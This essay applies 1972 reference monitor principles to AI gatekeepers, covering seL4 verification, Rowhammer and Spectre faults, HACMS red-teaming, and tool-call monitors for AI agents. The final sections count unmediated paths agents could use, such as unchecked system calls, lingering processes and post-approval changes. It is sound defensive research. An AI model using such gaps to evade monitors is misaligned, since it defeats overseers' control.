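# Reference monitor principles applied to guaranteed-safe AI gatekeepers

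## The three requirements of 1972 and the AI gatekeeper

In computer security, a reference monitor is the abstract idea of a check on every access a program makes to data, other programs or devices. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force set out three conditions such a check must meet before anyone can rely on it: nobody can tamper with it, it checks every access, and it is small enough for people to show that it is correct. AI safety researchers have since proposed a similar arrangement for advanced AI systems, in which a component called a gatekeeper stands between the AI and the world. The gatekeeper lets an output take effect only if there is a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the output is safe.

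The 1972 mechanism compares a request with a list of permissions, whereas a gatekeeper has to work out what an output would do to, say, an electricity grid, which requires a mathematical description of the grid. That description can be large and can be wrong, so it is unclear whether a gatekeeper can meet the 1972 conditions. The answer depends partly on what the panel meant by those conditions.

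### Mixed clearances and the malicious user

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, traced the Air Force's problem to time-sharing. Earlier computers served one user at a time, so staff could isolate each job and protect it as its data required. Time-sharing machines held the programs and data of several users in memory at once, and only the operating system kept them apart. Few security officers believed that an operating system could do this against a determined user. Most installations therefore cleared every user for the most secret data on the machine.

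That policy was expensive. Two Air Force commands estimated that less than one percent of the data in their planned systems was classified, yet the whole system needed protection. In the first volume of Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the panel guessed that a technical solution might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent. The commands wanted "open use", in which users would write and run their own programs, and some users would lack clearance for part of the data or have no clearance at all.

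Open use introduces what the panel called the malicious user, a person with legitimate access who deliberately tries to get past the controls. The panel chose the term to avoid arguing about motives, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled clerk present the same technical problem. Guards, procedures and encrypted lines keep outsiders away from a computer, but they don't stop someone who already has an account and can program the machine.

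Such a user had a good chance of success because of the hardware's design. The processor confined an ordinary program to its own region of memory but let the operating system reach all of memory, which it needed to do its work. When a program requested a service, such as reading a file, the operating system carried out the request with this full access, and on most machines the service routine could not identify its caller. A programmer who found one flaw anywhere in this privileged code could make the operating system fetch any data he wanted, so every part of the operating system had to be correct.

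The panel thought that nobody could establish this. Operating systems of the time ran to 100,000 instructions or more, and Anderson called it virtually impossible to validate the design and code of something so large and complex. Validating the running system was even harder, because nobody had a practical way to check that every possible path through the code gave a correct result. Trial attacks could not establish it either. The Air Force knew of several "tiger teams" that had tried to break into systems, and all had succeeded. But Anderson pointed out that a failed attempt would only have left the system's security unknown.

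### Tamper proof, always invoked, small enough

The panel proposed reducing the amount of code that has to be right, using the idea of a reference monitor. It credited the idea to Butler Lampson, to G. S. Graham and Peter Denning, and to others who had worked on models of access control. The permissions can be pictured as a table in which each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object (a file, a device, another program), and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object, for example read but not write. The reference monitor checks every access against the table. The panel called the actual hardware and software that do the checking the reference validation mechanism, and it laid down three principles for it.

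The mechanism must be tamper proof. Anderson regarded this as self-evident, because if anyone can alter the mechanism, by a program or by hand, nobody can guarantee its integrity or certify the system.

The mechanism must always be invoked, a requirement later writers often call complete mediation. The check has to cover all programs, including the operating system itself. Anderson noted that if the designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper proof and small.

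Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for analysis and tests to establish that it is correct. The panel took this to mean that people must be able to prove it "complete, faithful to the model, and correctly implemented". Elsewhere in the same volume, Anderson put the condition in terms of testing, "exhaustively if necessary". The panel argued that unless this condition is met, no one can know that the check works in all cases, so there is no basis for certification.

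That last principle requires more than its usual short form, "keep it small", suggests. The mechanism must be complete, meaning that it covers every kind of access that matters. It must be faithful, meaning that it makes the decisions a written security model prescribes, so someone has to have written that model. It must also be correctly implemented, meaning that the code and hardware carry out the design. A fifty-line program could lack all three properties. Small size helps here only because it lets people check for them.

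The panel applied the principles to the Honeywell 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The machine had a register that confined each user's program to its own memory, which was a reference monitor of a sort. But most of GCOS III ran with the register's check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself was counted as the reference validation mechanism, Anderson answered, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and was far too large to analyse. Successful break-ins had already shown that it was not tamperproof. The example shows how the requirements can conflict, since a designer can often make a check universal by drawing its boundary wider, but then there is more inside the boundary to verify.

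To escape this, the panel looked to computers that used descriptors, which are short records of what a program may access, stored where the program cannot change them. The hardware checks them at every access. Most of the operating system can then run with only the rights of the user whose request it is serving. Only the record of permissions, the programs that maintain it and the functions that create the descriptors must still be trusted. The panel expected these parts to be considerably smaller than a whole operating system, and called the security part of the system the security kernel. The panel did not prove that anyone could build one. Researchers first proved a general-purpose kernel, seL4, correct down to its code decades later.

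### The mechanism is not the model

Anderson explicitly distinguished the reference validation mechanism, which contains programs while they run, from the model, which is an ideal description of a secure system. The panel wanted the model written first. It had to cover the system's intended use, its environment, the threat, and the rules of authorisation. For the Air Force, these were general programming, a mixed population of users, a malicious user among them, and data from unclassified to top secret. Under different specifications, "secure" would mean something else. Certification then required proving that the system in the model is secure and demonstrating that the real system corresponds to the model.

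David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known model of this kind a few years later. Their rules allow a subject to read only data at or below its security level, and to write only at or above that level. They proved that a system that starts in a secure state and changes only according to these rules will stay secure.

These models define which accesses are acceptable. They do not predict what happens in the world afterwards, which is easy to miss because AI researchers use "model" for something that does predict. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990) illustrates the difference with a traffic light. The policy for the whole junction is that cars do not collide. The engineer turns this into a short rule for the light alone, that two conflicting directions never show green together, and can verify a light against it completely. But the rule prevents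 collisions only if drivers can see the light and obey it. A light stuck on red in every direction satisfies the rule, but cars may still collide once drivers lose patience and ignore it.

The 1972 panel similarly left much outside the mechanism. Anderson listed reliable user identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware as things that the reference monitor concept assumes but does not provide. Clearances could also be on this list. A clearance is in effect a prediction that a person will keep secrets, and such predictions sometimes fail. The panel mentioned Martin and Mitchell, two cleared American cryptologists who had defected to the Soviet Union in 1960. A perfect reference validation mechanism would have let both men read everything their clearances allowed.

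### The trusted computing base

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense turned the panel's principles into a scheme for rating commercial products, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), commonly called the Orange Book. It restated the three requirements and required a security kernel to meet them. But a standard that admitted only security kernels would have covered very few products, and the Department wanted trusted systems to become widely available.

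So the Department of Defense introduced a broader term, the trusted computing base, for all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. The base may be a small kernel, a filter placed in front of a larger system, or the entire system. Nothing outside it has to be trusted to maintain protection. The Department said the term was meant to include systems whose checking mechanism was too large or complex to fully meet the requirement of smallness. Such systems could still earn a low rating. When designers had added security to an existing product, the base spread over much of the system, and evaluators had to rely on tests that could not be exhaustive because the base was so complex.

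The standard also replaced Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small with a requirement that the trusted computing base be "of sufficiently simple organization and complexity" for complete analysis and testing. The new wording is easier to interpret loosely, but it is arguably closer to the panel's purpose, since a well-structured program of 10,000 lines may be easier to verify than a tangled one of 2,000.

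Another detail in the definition matters for AI. The Department of Defense noted that a trusted computing base can enforce its policy correctly only if administrators enter the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. A correct mechanism can therefore give a wrong result if a parameter is wrong, and the standard did not require anyone to verify what administrators entered.

### What a gatekeeper consists of

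*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. This definition covers more than gatekeepers, since the guarantee may concern the AI system as a whole. A gatekeeper applies the scheme to each output before it takes effect. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, has funded research in this direction.

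Suppose two parallel lines connect a power station to a city, and each overheats if it carries more than 100 megawatts. An AI proposes settings that would send 180 megawatts over the two lines.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs change the world. Here it consists of the equations for how power divides between the lines. If the lines are electrically identical, each will carry 90 megawatts. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that a world model is needed because, without one, we can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, whereas people mostly care about outcomes.

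The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, in this case that neither line carries more than 100 megawatts. "Safety" here covers the most important requirements on the system's behaviour, whatever they are, though specialists in formal methods use the word for a narrower class of rules.

The verifier produces the guarantee that the proposal meets the specification according to the world model. In the strongest case the guarantee is a proof, and the verifier issues a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the claim and is easier to check than to find. The certificate for two lines is a little arithmetic, but for a national grid with uncertain demand it could be very long and take a great deal of computation to find. A proof checker, a comparatively simple program, goes through the certificate's steps and accepts or rejects them. Where no proof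 is available, Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

If the certificate passes, the gatekeeper sends the setting to the power station. Otherwise it blocks the setting. Neither the AI nor the program that searched for the certificate needs to be trustworthy, because a correct checker will reject a false certificate. The design is attractive because a large component that nobody understands can do the work while a small one that people understand decides what gets through. The security kernel appealed to the Air Force for the same reason.

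Now suppose an engineer has replaced one of the lines, and the old line has half the impedance (the opposition to the flow of current) of the new one. Power then divides two to one, so the old line carries 120 megawatts and overheats. Nobody tampered with the gatekeeper or bypassed it, and the proof checker made no mistake. The proof was valid, but it described the grid as it was before the line was replaced.

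An entry in Anderson's table of permissions, such as "Smith may read this file", holds because somebody with authority decided it. The decision may be foolish, but it cannot be false in the way a claim about impedance can. The closest equivalent to such a claim in the 1972 scheme is the clearance behind the entry, which the panel kept out of the mechanism.

### Two readings of "small enough"

Whether the gatekeeper in this example meets the smallness requirement depends on which parts must be small enough to verify. On the narrow reading, the requirement covers only the mechanism that makes the decision, which here means the proof checker and the few lines of code that forward or block a setting. On the wide reading, it covers the gatekeeper's whole trusted base, which is everything whose error or corruption could let a forbidden action through. That adds the world model, the safety specification,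 the measurements that supply the impedances, and the compiler and hardware underneath the checker.

The old texts support both readings. The narrow reading is favoured by the 1972 principle, which names only the reference validation mechanism, by the panel's assumption of sound hardware and properly identified users, and by the Orange Book's treatment of clearances. The wide reading is supported by Anderson, who wanted compilers either certified free of hidden entry points or their output independently checked, even though a compiler makes no decisions while the system runs. Lampson gave the wide reading as a rule that if a component belongs to the trusted computing base, so does every component it depends on.

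Lampson's example of good design satisfies both readings. An elevator may have elaborate controls for scheduling and answering calls, but it also has a simple brake that stops the car if it exceeds a fixed speed. The brake does not depend on the controls, so errors in the controls cannot make the elevator unsafe. The two readings differ only when a small mechanism depends on something large.

The narrow reading is too easy to satisfy, because a designer can move whatever is hard to verify out of the checker and into a file that the checker consults. In the extreme case, ten lines of code that query a huge neural network for a safety verdict and act on it would count as small. The wide reading is impossible to satisfy if applied without limit. Lampson traced dependencies down to the physics of the chips and out to the power supply and the security officers, and no system is small by that standard.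 But his practical advice was only to find the dependencies, keep them few, make each as simple as possible, and examine each carefully. That is probably the most we can reasonably require under the wide reading, and it is still far stricter than the narrow reading.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that the world model is part of the trusted base. They wrote that people must be able to trust its correctness, so it should ideally be interpretable, and they graded kinds of world model by how much safety each could give. They defended relying on a world model by arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the real world, which may be mistaken, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. On this view, the gatekeeper preserves the doctrine of the small trusted base and moves the trust to a model that people can inspect.

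The defence works against any rival method that hides its assumptions in training data. It is weaker against Anderson's complaint. Anyone with the listings could read all 200,000 instructions of GCOS III, but the panel could not establish by reading them that they were right. A world model for two power lines fits on a page, and an engineer can compare it with the lines. A world model that includes the behaviour of a city's inhabitants may be fully explicit and still be impossible to check. People have to settle case by case which kind a gatekeeper needs and whether they can verify it.

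## seL4: a kernel small enough to prove correct

Attempts to build the security kernel that Anderson's panel had asked for began within about a year of its report. Walker's 1980 conference paper, *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, surveys them. The Air Force and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research company, started in 1973 by writing operating systems from scratch. From 1974 MIT, Honeywell and MITRE worked on a kernel for Multics, a large time-sharing system, and a group at UCLA began one for the PDP-11 minicomputer. In 1978 Ford Aerospace won a government contract to build KSOS, a production system with a security kernel and a Unix-compatible interface.

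The proofs lagged well behind the designs. Walker treated trust in a system as a chain that runs from the security policy through each module's specification, program text and compiled machine code to the hardware. He noted that a failure at any link could compromise the whole system, and he rated the specification and the program text as the highest risks. Researchers could write security assertions for each module, but they had to check by hand or with an interactive tool that the program obeyed them. Verifying the compiler was beyond the state of the art. None of these projects produced a machine-checked proof that covered the code of a complete kernel. A research group now at UNSW Sydney finished the first such proof, for seL4, in 2009.

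Hardware also affected how much a kernel had to contain. On the PDP-11, devices such as disks could write anywhere in memory unchecked, so every device driver had to be inside the kernel and be trustworthy. Honeywell gave one of its minicomputers a hardware module that checked devices' memory accesses like any others, so the drivers could move out of the kernel. seL4's developers still face a version of this problem.

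### What a microkernel leaves out

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with access to all memory and every device. In a conventional system, the kernel includes the file system, the network software and the device drivers. In a microkernel system, these run as ordinary programs, and the kernel keeps only what it needs to share the machine among them and isolate them from one another. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) puts a typical conventional kernel at about a thousand times the size of a microkernel.

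seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of source code. It lets one program call another, lets programs signal each other, sets up regions of memory, runs threads, limits how much processor time each thread gets, and passes on interrupts from devices. It has no file system and no drivers. Heiser, who is one of its creators, called it "the assembly language of OSes", and he acknowledged that this makes it hard to use without a further layer of software on top.

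Small size alone would not have made seL4 secure. At a common estimate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, an unverified kernel of 10,000 lines would contain 10 to 30 bugs, any of which might let an attacker in. Researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in commercial systems that use microkernels, including QNX and INTEGRITY. But seL4's small size makes a proof feasible, which is not yet the case for a kernel like that of Linux. According to Heiser, verification effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

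### How capabilities decide each access

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is a token that refers to one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and carries certain rights over it, such as the right to read but not to write. The kernel stores these tokens in memory that programs can't write to, so a program can't forge one. In the table of permissions from the 1972 report, a program's capabilities correspond to its row.

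To request an operation, a program calls the kernel and indicates which of its capabilities it is using. The kernel looks up the capability, checks that its rights cover the request, and then either performs the operation or returns an error. A program without a capability for an object cannot even refer to it.

Programs read and write memory too often for the kernel to handle each access. Instead, a program uses its capability for a page to have the kernel add that page to a page table, which lists the memory the program can reach. The kernel decides whether to allow access once, when it adds the page, and the processor's memory management unit enforces that decision by checking the table at every read and write.

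Capabilities also solve a problem that the 1972 panel found in computers of its day, where privileged code carried out requests with its own full access. Suppose a service can write to every file on a system, and a user asks it to write its output over a file that the user isn't allowed to change. If the service uses its own rights, the request succeeds. Security researchers call such a service a confused deputy. In a capability system, the user must pass a capability for the output file with the request, so the request fails if the user doesn't have one.

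The kernel leaves other programs to decide who should hold which capabilities. At startup it hands all free memory to a first program, which divides the memory up and passes capabilities to other programs. A holder can pass on a capability with the same or fewer rights and can revoke it later. A designer can give several untrusted programs a channel to one trusted program, such as a firewall, and no channels to each other, so that all their communication has to go through the trusted program. An AI gatekeeper could use this arrangement directly, with the AI running as one of the untrusted programs and the gatekeeper taking the firewall's place.

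### The chain of proofs

The central proof, of functional correctness, shows that the C code behaves only as a formal specification describes. The specification defines, in mathematical logic, what each call to the kernel does to the kernel's state. It omits implementation details, such as the layout of a list in memory.

The proof works by refinement. R(a, c) means that an abstract state a, as the specification describes it, correctly represents a concrete state c of the running code. The proof shows that if R(a, c) holds and the code moves from c to a new state c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some state a′ for which R(a′, c′) holds. Repeating this argument for each step shows that every run of the code corresponds to a run that the specification permits. This rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, because an overflow would put the code in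 a state that matches none in a permitted run.

A kernel that faithfully implemented a bad specification would still be insecure. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, warned in *The Proof* that formal proofs establish exactly what their authors state, which is not necessarily what they meant. The group therefore proved further theorems about the specification. These theorems show that a program running on seL4 can't change data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with another program's access to resources (availability), or learn another program's information without authorisation (confidentiality). The functional correctness proof carries these results over to the C code.

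The security theorems hold only if the system is configured correctly. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* gives the example that integrity fails if a designer grants two supposedly isolated components write access to each other. The Orange Book left the same gap, because it did not protect against wrongly entered clearances. seL4's developers have narrowed the gap with a language for describing which component holds which capabilities and a program that provably sets up the system to match the description. People still have to judge whether the description is the one they want.

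The last step in the chain concerns the compiler. The group uses GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and very likely has bugs. The developers use separate tools to prove that the machine code GCC produces behaves as the C code does, instead of verifying GCC itself. Anderson had suggested this kind of independent check on a compiler's output as one of two remedies. On processors that support the check, the compiler is no longer part of the trusted base.

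### What the proof cost, and what it covers in 2026

The first functional correctness proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on tools that other projects could reuse. It needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser maintained that traditional high-assurance development costs no less and guarantees nothing, but he conceded that the effort is justified only for a component that many systems reuse.

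By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, roughly a hundred for each line of the kernel. That ratio isn't comparable with the first one because it includes the security theorems and proofs for several kinds of processor. The developers have to adapt the proofs to each processor family because page tables and other details differ. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and two announcements. Heiser (2021) reported the machine-code proof for RISC-V, an open processor design, in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. In 2026 *seL4 News* announced that the company Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, the family used in most phones.

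| Processor family | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved (2026) | not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | proved | proved | proved (2021) |
| 64-bit x86 | proved | not listed | not listed | not listed |

These proofs cover only particular configurations of the kernel, which leave out some important features. The version that enforces strict limits on processor time had no complete functional correctness proof until 2026, when Proofcraft finished one for RISC-V only. Car makers and others need that version to run critical and non-critical tasks on one chip. The proofs also cover only a single processor core, whereas most modern chips have several. On one core, the kernel can finish each call before starting the next, but on several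 cores, two calls may overlap and each may change data the other is using. The UNSW group is working on a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, so that each copy can behave as it would on a single-core machine.

Proofs may be getting easier to produce. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software") reported in 2026 that Anthropic had used its Claude model to write about 180 million lines of proof covering 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. A separate proof checker accepted the results. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the theorems establish only that the code won't crash under stated conditions, a much weaker property than functional correctness. Still, a typical proof ran to 600,000 lines, and no human had to write or read it line by line.

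### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that must hold for the theorems to apply to a real machine, some of which concern code. The proofs assume that the kernel's roughly 340 lines of assembly language, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and controlling hardware directly, are correct. They also assume that about 1,200 lines of startup code have loaded the kernel and put it in a sound initial state. The developers have reviewed both sets of code by hand.

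Other assumptions concern the hardware. The processor must work as the formal model predicts, and the caches, which hold copies of recently used data, must not alter the kernel's behaviour. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. A network card, for example, writes incoming data wherever its driver specifies, so a malicious driver could make the card overwrite the kernel. Many machines have a unit that restricts where devices can write, much like Honeywell's module of the 1970s, but none of the verified configurations accounts for it. Builders who want the theorems to hold must therefore verify the drivers of such devices.

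The confidentiality proof is also limited to channels in the hardware model, which does not include timing. Suppose two programs take turns on a processor and share a cache. If one program loads different data depending on a secret, the other can time its own reads, work out which parts of the cache have changed, and infer something about the secret without the kernel ever granting it access.

Finally, the software that checks the proofs must be correct. The Foundation considers an error there very unlikely and advises anyone with doubts about the proofs to worry about the other assumptions instead.

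The defect record supports that advice. According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but the developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a serious case. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with enough capabilities could map a page of memory, remove the page table that contained it, and then ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on the missing page. The kernel would fault, crashing the whole system. The flaw was in every earlier version and affected verified configurations too, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works.

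The developers then audited the code that the proofs leave out and issued another release later in 2026, which fixed a number of problems that Anthropic had reported. The proofs helped even with this unverified code, because the auditors could use the list of assumptions to decide where to look. In an ordinary kernel, they would have had to suspect every line.

### How a hardware fault defeats a verified kernel

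In 1980 Walker rated the risk from circuit electronics as low and the risk from device physics as very low, because engineers were confident that both would perform as expected. Attackers have since learned to cause hardware faults using software alone. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program uses only memory it has permission to use, but accesses the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows.

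Suppose one of the flipped bits is in a page table. An entry that pointed to page 12, which the program may write to, now points to page 13, because the two numbers differ by a single binary digit. If page 13 holds the kernel's own records of permissions, the memory management unit will let the program rewrite them. The kernel made no error and the theorem is still true, but it assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it, and the bit flip violated that assumption. Heiser said of such attacks that "all bets are off", and a cosmic ray that flips the wrong bit could have the same effect.

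Processors can also leak information while computing correct results. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) records that the developers added defences for x86 processors against two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre. These attacks exploit the way processors execute instructions before checking whether they should run. The processor discards the results of instructions that should not have run, but traces remain in the cache, from which a program can infer data it has no permission to read.

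Some timing channels can't be closed by any kernel on existing hardware. A kernel can try to clear the cache and similar components whenever the processor switches between programs, but Sison (2026) recounted earlier tests in which the x86 and Arm processors examined had no instruction for clearing many of these components. His group at UNSW has been trying to prove that seL4 can prevent timing leaks on suitable hardware, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) described that work as still in progress.

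### HACMS and the attempt to break in

The best-known test of whether attackers can get past seL4 in a working system came from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran it to find out whether software built with formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. The programme concentrated on a small quadcopter with open-source software and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Researchers developed their techniques on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017), published by CSIRO, the Australian research agency that took part, confirms that both aircraft ended up running on seL4.

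Fisher described in *Formal Methods at Scale* how a red team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles at the start of the programme and again after each of its three 18-month phases. Cofer (2018) reported that the team had all the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. These conditions are close to the ones Anderson had in mind, since his malicious user understood the system and the panel did not rely on secrecy to stop him.

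The original vehicles were easy to hack. Air & Space Forces Magazine described a demonstration in which hackers entered the unprotected quadcopter through a known flaw in its video camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link, and flew it back to their own base. According to DARPA, the red team reached the original helicopter's flight-control computer and had control of the whole system.

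After the rebuild, the red team had six weeks to attack the helicopter and failed to get in. DARPA then gave the team access to the partition that ran the camera, which was not critical to flight, but the team could not break out of it. In 2021 DARPA brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention, and invited attendees to attack it. Heiser reported that nobody compromised the system.

The camera experiment is the most informative part because DARPA started the attackers inside one partition, which directly tested the isolation between partitions. The six weeks of failed attacks tested everything on the helicopter at once, including flight software that researchers had generated from formal specifications, so that result can't be attributed to the kernel alone. The camera had been the way into the unprotected quadcopter, but on the rebuilt helicopter, control of the camera software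 did not give attackers access to the rest of the system.

Anderson's caution about tiger teams applies here: a failed attack does not show that a system is secure. The red team was also helping the builders, who used its findings from each round to improve the next version. HACMS therefore shows only that skilled attackers with full documentation couldn't find a way through in the time they had. The evidence that no way exists is the integrity proof, which depends on its assumptions. Neither the proof nor the test covers what an attacker can do with a partition's legitimate access. An attacker who controls the camera can send false pictures to any program that accepts them, and the kernel will deliver them.

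### seL4 against the three requirements

seL4 comes very close to being always invoked. A program can reach another program's memory, a device or a channel only through a capability, and the kernel or the memory management unit checks every use. The exception is a device that writes directly to memory, since its accesses pass through neither check unless the machine has extra hardware and somebody has configured it correctly. Timing leaks are a different matter. They involve no access to a forbidden object, so a reference monitor could check every access and still not stop them.

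The evidence for tamperproofing is stronger for seL4 than for any earlier kernel. It includes a proof that programs can't alter the kernel's data and a test in which expert attackers failed. In both cases the protection comes from isolation, which also covers programs running on top of the kernel, so a designer could use it to keep an AI from altering the gatekeeper that checks its outputs. The remaining vulnerabilities are hardware faults and unverified code, and the 2026 crash shows that unverified code is a practical concern.

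seL4 is plainly small enough to verify if the requirement covers only the mechanism, because people have verified it. If the requirement covers the whole trusted base, the answer is less clear. The developers have removed the compiler from that base on some processors and reduced the unproved kernel code to about 1,500 lines. But the processor remains, and it is far more complicated than the kernel. The proofs contain a mathematical model of how it behaves, and that model can be wrong about the physical machine in the same way that a model of a power grid can be wrong about the grid. The difference is that a processor is an engineered object with a published specification, and millions of identical copies are in use.

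seL4 needs no model of the outside world beyond the processor. To decide whether a program may write to page 12, the kernel only has to check its own records, without predicting anything. seL4's specification can therefore be short and complete, but this also limits what the kernel can enforce. If an AI holds a capability to send settings to a power station, seL4 can guarantee that no other program tampers with the message on its way, but it will deliver the message even if the setting would overheat a line.

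## Monitors on AI agents' tool calls, and whether every action passes through them

An isolating kernel such as seL4 can limit an AI to a single channel to the outside world, but another program must then decide which of the AI's requests to grant. AI agents make most of these requests as tool calls, and several researchers have built monitors that check the calls before they take effect. These monitors mainly concern Anderson's requirement that the check is always invoked. An agent on an ordinary computer can act through many channels, and a monitor on one of them does not check the others.

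### What a tool call is

A language model on its own only produces text and has no side effects. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (pieces of text) and returns a probability for each possible next token. To turn a model into an agent, developers add a program called a harness, which runs the model in a loop and acts on what it writes. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for fetching web pages, and describes the arguments each tool takes. When the model writes a tool's name and arguments in the agreed format, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next step.

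Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called a tool server publishes a list of its tools, and the harness sends it requests in a format that is the same for every model and harness. A monitor that can parse this format can therefore check requests from many different agents.

A tool call resembles a system call, which is a program's request for the kernel to open a file or send data. But the kernel checks system calls in a protected mode that the program can't enter. Many agents have no such boundary, because their checks are in a software library that runs inside the agent's own process. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) argues that no such library can be tamperproof, because the agent's code has the same rights over the library's memory as the library does.

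Safety rules written into the model's prompt are weaker still. Li and colleagues judged that these rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements. The model might not follow the rules, other text in the same input can override them, and nobody can verify how a neural network will respond to them.

### One call, from request to effect

Son put the monitor, which he called a gateway, in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run in a sandbox that confines them to their own memory, and they can affect the rest of the system only through functions the kernel provides.

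Suppose a user asks an agent to send a quarterly report to her accountant. The model writes a call to a file-sending tool, with the file's path and the accountant's address as arguments. The gateway receives this call before the tool runs. It first checks that the tool exists and that the arguments match the tool's published description, so it would refuse a call with no recipient. It then compares the agent's trust level with the minimum level for that tool. Anima OS has four trust levels, and agents of unknown origin can't run system commands.

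If the agent's level is high enough, the gateway checks that the agent hasn't made too many calls in a short time and searches the arguments for known patterns of manipulation. It then asks a language model whether the call looks dangerous. Finally, it applies twelve written rules, one of which stops low-trust agents from posting data to private network addresses. A refusal at any stage prevents the tool from running. If the call passes every stage, the tool sends the report.

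The gateway also records its decision in a log. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so if anyone alters an old entry, the hash in the next one no longer matches. If the language model is unavailable, the gateway refuses all calls. In Son's measurements, the language model took about a third of a second per call, and everything else together took about 11 microseconds.

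The gateway checks the call as written, but the call's effect may differ. In the example, the gateway receives the report's path but not its contents. If another program replaces the file before the tool opens it, the accountant receives something that the gateway never checked. Son left such races out of scope for agents that run concurrently.

An agent may also change the recipient after a person has approved a message, or use one approval twice. To prevent this, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, required the check to apply to the final action with every parameter filled in, and made each approval valid for one use. In each of 100 trials on a simulated money transfer, 32 processes tried to use the same approval at once, and exactly one succeeded.

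### How to count paths

Researchers assess how close a monitor comes to being always invoked by listing the ways an agent can act and checking which ones the monitor covers.

The first version of *Governed MCP* claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths. In a July 2026 revision, Son withdrew that claim and reported that it mediated 43 of 59. For the new count, a test program inside Anima OS listed every function, tool and system call that an agent could use to reach the system directly, and recorded which check, if any, applied to each. It also sent a trial call for each tool through the gateway without executing it.

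| Kind of path | Total | Checked | Only returns descriptive information | Uses no protected resource | Should be checked but is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Son considers ten of the 16 unmediated paths harmless. Five only return information, such as the catalogue of tools, and five touch nothing that the gateway protects. The other six are system calls that store and retrieve data or send and receive messages. These are real gaps, and Son planned to put them behind the gateway in a later version.

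Coverage is 73 percent of all paths, or 88 percent of the paths that reach a protected resource. Among the functions and tools open to a sandboxed agent, it is 100 percent of those that need a check. None of these figures measures risk, because one unchecked path that can send data is enough for an agent to send a file. Anderson's requirement is met only at 100 percent, and a lower figure is useful mainly because it comes with a list of what to fix.

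The list of paths may be incomplete, since a test program finds only the kinds of path its author thought to include. The total fell from 123 to 59 between versions of the paper, even though Son had added functions to the system in the meantime. The total also depends on how finely one counts. A tool that runs system commands counts as one path in Anima OS, but a single command can start other programs, open network connections or schedule a job for later.

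Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, counted by type of route instead, to compare monitors in different positions. They identified 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect. These include a request to a remote tool server, a request to a tool server on the same machine, a direct network connection, a process that keeps running after the call ends, and a task delegated to another agent. They then considered eight arrangements, from no monitor to one in the operating system's kernel, and worked out which routes each one checks.

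A route could also be classified as "prevented", meaning that something other than the monitor's policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. Prevention serves Anderson's purpose as well as a check does, because an action that can't happen needs no decision. Some results were conditional. For example, whether a monitor covers a delegated task depends on whether the second agent runs under the same controls.

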